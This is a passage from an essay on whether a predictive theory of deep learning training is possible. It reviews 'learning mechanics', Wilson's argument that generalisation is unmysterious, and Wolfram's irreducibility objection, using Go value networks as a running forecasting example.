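Simon and colleagues argue that a theory is emerging, and they call it "learning mechanics" because it treats training as a kind of motion. The gradient moves the weights through the space of all possible settings, much as forces move objects through physical space. Researchers have an advantage over physicists because they wrote the equations of motion themselves and can record every weight at every step. But the motion is difficult to analyze because an enormous number of weights affect one another and because it depends on data nobody knows how to describe simply.

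Their evidence is of five kinds, beginning with simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly. Without its nonlinear steps, a network can compute only weighted sums of its inputs, but its training still resembles that of a real network in several ways. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, from suitable starting weights, such a network learns each component of a task independently. If *s* is the strength of a component in the data and *a* is how much of it a two-layer network has learned, then

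d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*).

The value of *a* grows slowly while it is close to zero, then faster, and levels off at *s*. Starting from *a* = 0.001, the network half learns a component of strength 4 in 1.04 units of time and one of strength 1 in 3.45. It therefore learns the strongest patterns first, one after another. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

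Another approach is to study infinitely wide networks, much as physicists derive the gas law for infinitely many molecules and then apply it to a real container of gas. These networks behave in one of two ways, depending on the scale of the final layer. If engineers scale that layer by 1/√width, the other weights barely move during training. The mathematics is then solvable, but the network never learns new features, and the theory often overestimates how much data a real network needs. If they scale it by 1/width, the weights have to move further and the network does learn features. This work led to μP, the method for carrying settings from small models to large ones.

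Simon and colleagues also point to simple laws that researchers found by measurement. Scaling laws are the best known, and another concerns sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. Suppose the weights are a distance *x* from the bottom of a valley with curvature λ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves them to (1 − ηλ)*x*. If ηλ is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last. This happens when the sharpness exceeds 2/η, which is 100 for a learning rate of 0.02. In experiments that use all the training data at every step, the sharpness of typical networks climbs to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists have since worked out that it stops climbing because the overshooting pushes the network towards flatter regions, but they can't yet explain why it climbs in realistic networks.

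Other rules cover the settings of a training run. With the simplest training method, doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples per step, while halving the number of steps, gives almost the same result. For methods such as Adam, theory suggests raising the learning rate only by the square root of the increase in examples per step. Going from 256 to 1,024 examples per step would therefore mean quadrupling the learning rate with the simplest method, but only doubling it with Adam.

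Finally, different networks often learn similar things. Image generators with different designs, given the same random noise, can produce nearly identical pictures. This is encouraging because a theory can ignore design details that don't affect the result. The evidence is less clear for networks' internal representations, since a 2026 study found that their apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

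The programme aims to predict the average case accurately rather than prove limits for the worst case. It predicts aggregate quantities, such as the loss, rather than individual weights, much as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following any molecule. Focusing on the average case avoids bounds like the 198 for policy iteration, which allowed for the most harmful errors in every round, but it gives up any protection against rare failures. An average-case theory could have predicted KataGo's strength in self-play perfectly and still missed its blindness to rings of stones, which an opponent can exploit in game after game.

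In 2014 hardly any of this work existed. Saxe's equation did, but it describes networks that only add up their inputs, which are useless for Go because a stone's worth depends on the stones around it. A finished theory might have let a forecaster measure some statistics of Go games and calculate how fast a value network's error would fall as it trained on more games, but nobody knows which statistics those would be. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect the theory to solve in the next decade, including describing natural data and predicting scaling exponents. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary, calls the exponent a good test because this one number depends on the data, the design and the training method. So far, Cagnetta and colleagues have come closest to predicting it, on two small collections of text.

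### Objections to the programme

Simon and colleagues answer several objections themselves. One is that people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that deep learning's success is recent, that researchers now have far more to measure, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. These are good reasons to keep looking, but they are not evidence that the search will succeed.

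Another objection is that theorists understand only very primitive networks. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of language models will take a long time, and they hope for useful theories of their parts in the meantime. Other critics say that only a model's high-level behaviour matters. Simon and colleagues answer that deep learning needs something like a physics, a biology and a psychology, and that they are working on the physics. In Go, such a physics would let a forecaster predict the network's error but not the result of a match.

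Some critics want a theory of data instead of a theory of learning. Simon and colleagues say both are necessary. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review*, a critical assessment of their paper, argues that the missing complexity is probably in the data, because sophisticated theories of learning have had so much trouble with the leading models. The reviewer replies that the learner matters too, since a rock can't generalise from any amount of data, and asks why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists.

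The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. This concerns who will find a theory and has no bearing on whether one is possible. Simon and colleagues think that, at least for a transitional period, breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI.

*Quick Paper Review* raises the more serious problem that the theory has mostly explained results people already knew. The reviewer had heard from engineers that the theory was no use for language models. The one notable exception was the work on settings such as μP, and the reviewer thinks people could have found those rules by experiment or with a toy model. That seems too harsh on μP, because its developers used the theory to choose a large model's settings before training it. The criticism is fair for much of the rest of the theory. Researchers measured the sharpness limit in realistic networks before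 theorists could explain why training settles there, and scaling laws still have no agreed explanation.

### Wilson's case that little is mysterious

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that long-standing theory already accounts for much of what people find strange about generalisation. The random-label experiment seemed to show that networks break the rules, since they can memorise noise and yet generalise from real images. Wilson gets the same behaviour from a polynomial, a sum of powers of *x* with adjustable coefficients. The polynomial may use very high powers, but it pays a penalty of

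γ^*j* × *w*²

for a coefficient *w* on the power *x*^*j*, where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 costs 2 points on *x* and 1,024 points on *x*^10. When the data lie on a straight line, the cheapest way to fit them is a straight line. When the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses the high powers and still hits every point.

Wilson calls this a soft preference, as opposed to a hard limit on what the model can represent. He tested a polynomial with powers up to 15 and this penalty. On every problem and amount of data he tried, it did at least as well as both a quadratic and the same polynomial without the penalty.

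He treats double descent similarly. As a model grows, its error on new data sometimes falls, rises and then falls again. The error peaks when the model has just enough weights to fit the training data, which leaves almost no choice in how to fit it. A larger model can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find a simple one. With a single training example whose *d* inputs all equal 1 and whose required output is 1, the smallest weights that work are 1/*d* each. Their squares add up to 1/*d*, so a larger model can fit the example with smaller weights. Physicists had described double descent by 1989, three decades before it became famous.

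Wilson's formal argument uses the compression bounds, which require an already trained network. He cites one that limits a network's error on the CIFAR10 photographs to 16.6%, although the network has millions of weights.

Simon and colleagues accept that networks tend towards simple solutions, but they think researchers will have to study training closely to explain why. Wilson thinks the training method matters less. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted its training data, and that network generalised about as well as one trained in the normal way. This suggests that most weights that fit the training data also generalise well. Wilson says it is still an open question why larger networks appear to tend more strongly towards simple solutions.

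In 2014 his argument would have been a good answer to anyone who thought a network with millions of weights could only memorise games. But it doesn't show whether training will find a simple rule, so it is consistent with both DeepMind's first value network, which memorised games, and the second, which did not.

*The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* objects that a purely statistical view misses crucial aspects of deep learning's success. Wilson similarly concedes that it isn't entirely clear why networks are so efficient at learning which inputs to treat as alike. Two photographs of faces turned at the same angle may differ in almost every pixel, yet a network can learn to represent them similarly. In Go, two positions that differ by one stone may have different winners, so a value network had to learn for itself which positions to treat as alike. The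 main uncertainty in 2014 was whether it could, and Wilson leaves this kind of learning unexplained.

Another problem is that his measure of simplicity ignores how long a program takes to run. He measures the simplicity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and he attributes the wide success of neural networks partly to real-world data being simple in this sense. By that measure perfect Go is extremely simple, because a short program can contain the rules and an exhaustive search, but no computer could finish running it. A forecaster needed to know whether there was a good rule for playing that a network could compute quickly enough, which can't be determined from the length of the shortest program.

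### Outcomes that only a run can show

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram doubts that machine learning will ever have a general science in the traditional mathematical sense. His argument is based on computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if there is no faster way to find its state after a million steps than to run all million. Wolfram thinks training picks out some complicated computation that happens to give the right answers, rather than building an orderly mechanism.

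Wolfram's evidence comes from very simple systems, such as cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule about each cell and its neighbours. He wanted a rule that produced a pattern surviving for exactly 40 steps. He started with a rule that did nothing and randomly changed one of its 27 entries at a time, discarding changes that took it further from this goal. Different runs found different rules, and he could see no clear mechanism in any of them. In a related system he could construct a simple solution by hand, but the random changes usually missed it.

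This is good evidence that a trained system may have no short explanation, but weaker evidence that nobody can predict whether training will work. When Wolfram used random changes to teach a similar system a mathematical function, different runs gave different solutions but almost always succeeded. Someone who had watched a few of those runs could have forecast that the next one would probably succeed too.

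Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, argue similarly that people seldom need to know every cell of a cellular automaton. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. They grouped its cells in threes and called a group black only if all three cells were black. The groups follow a much simpler rule, under which a group is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now, so every finite black region shrinks steadily and disappears. They found a simplified version of this kind for 240 of the 256 basic rules. However, only one of the 256 was known to be irreducible, and the predictable version they found for it is trivial because it tracks a pattern that can occur only at the start. They therefore showed that irreducible systems can have predictable features, but not that these include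 the features people care about.

A separate argument against a predictive theory comes from computational hardness. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that, under Japanese rules, the time needed to work out the winner from any Go position grows faster than any fixed power of the board's width. A few years later, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that it is also hard, in the worst case, to decide whether a network of just three units can fit a given set of examples. Most researchers believe that no method could predict this quickly for every set. But these too are worst-case results. AlphaGo didn't need perfect play or perfect weights, and a forecaster needed an answer only for Go.

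The complexity of real data is a better reason to think that people must run a system to find out what it can do. Simon and colleagues remark that people invented deep learning because it is so hard to write down a formula that tells dogs from cats. If someone in 2014 had been able to describe exactly what makes a Go position winning, programmers could have used that description instead of a network. A forecast would require a measurement that shows a learnable pattern exists without spelling the pattern out. The correlations between words may be such a measurement for text. The effective horizon does something similar for small games, but nobody can calculate it for Go.

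Scaling laws show that predicting a result doesn't always require a full-size run. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, and Jones forecast results in Hex from smaller boards. Both forecasts still depended on smaller runs, and scaling curves can bend without warning, as they did in Oware. This evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, in which people have to run a system but can often start with a small one.

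No theory available in 2014 could have shown that a network could judge Go positions, but a researcher could have trained a small value network on games from a 9-by-9 board and measured its error on new games. A low error would have been evidence that a network could also judge positions on the full board, though nobody then knew how far that result would hold as the board grew.
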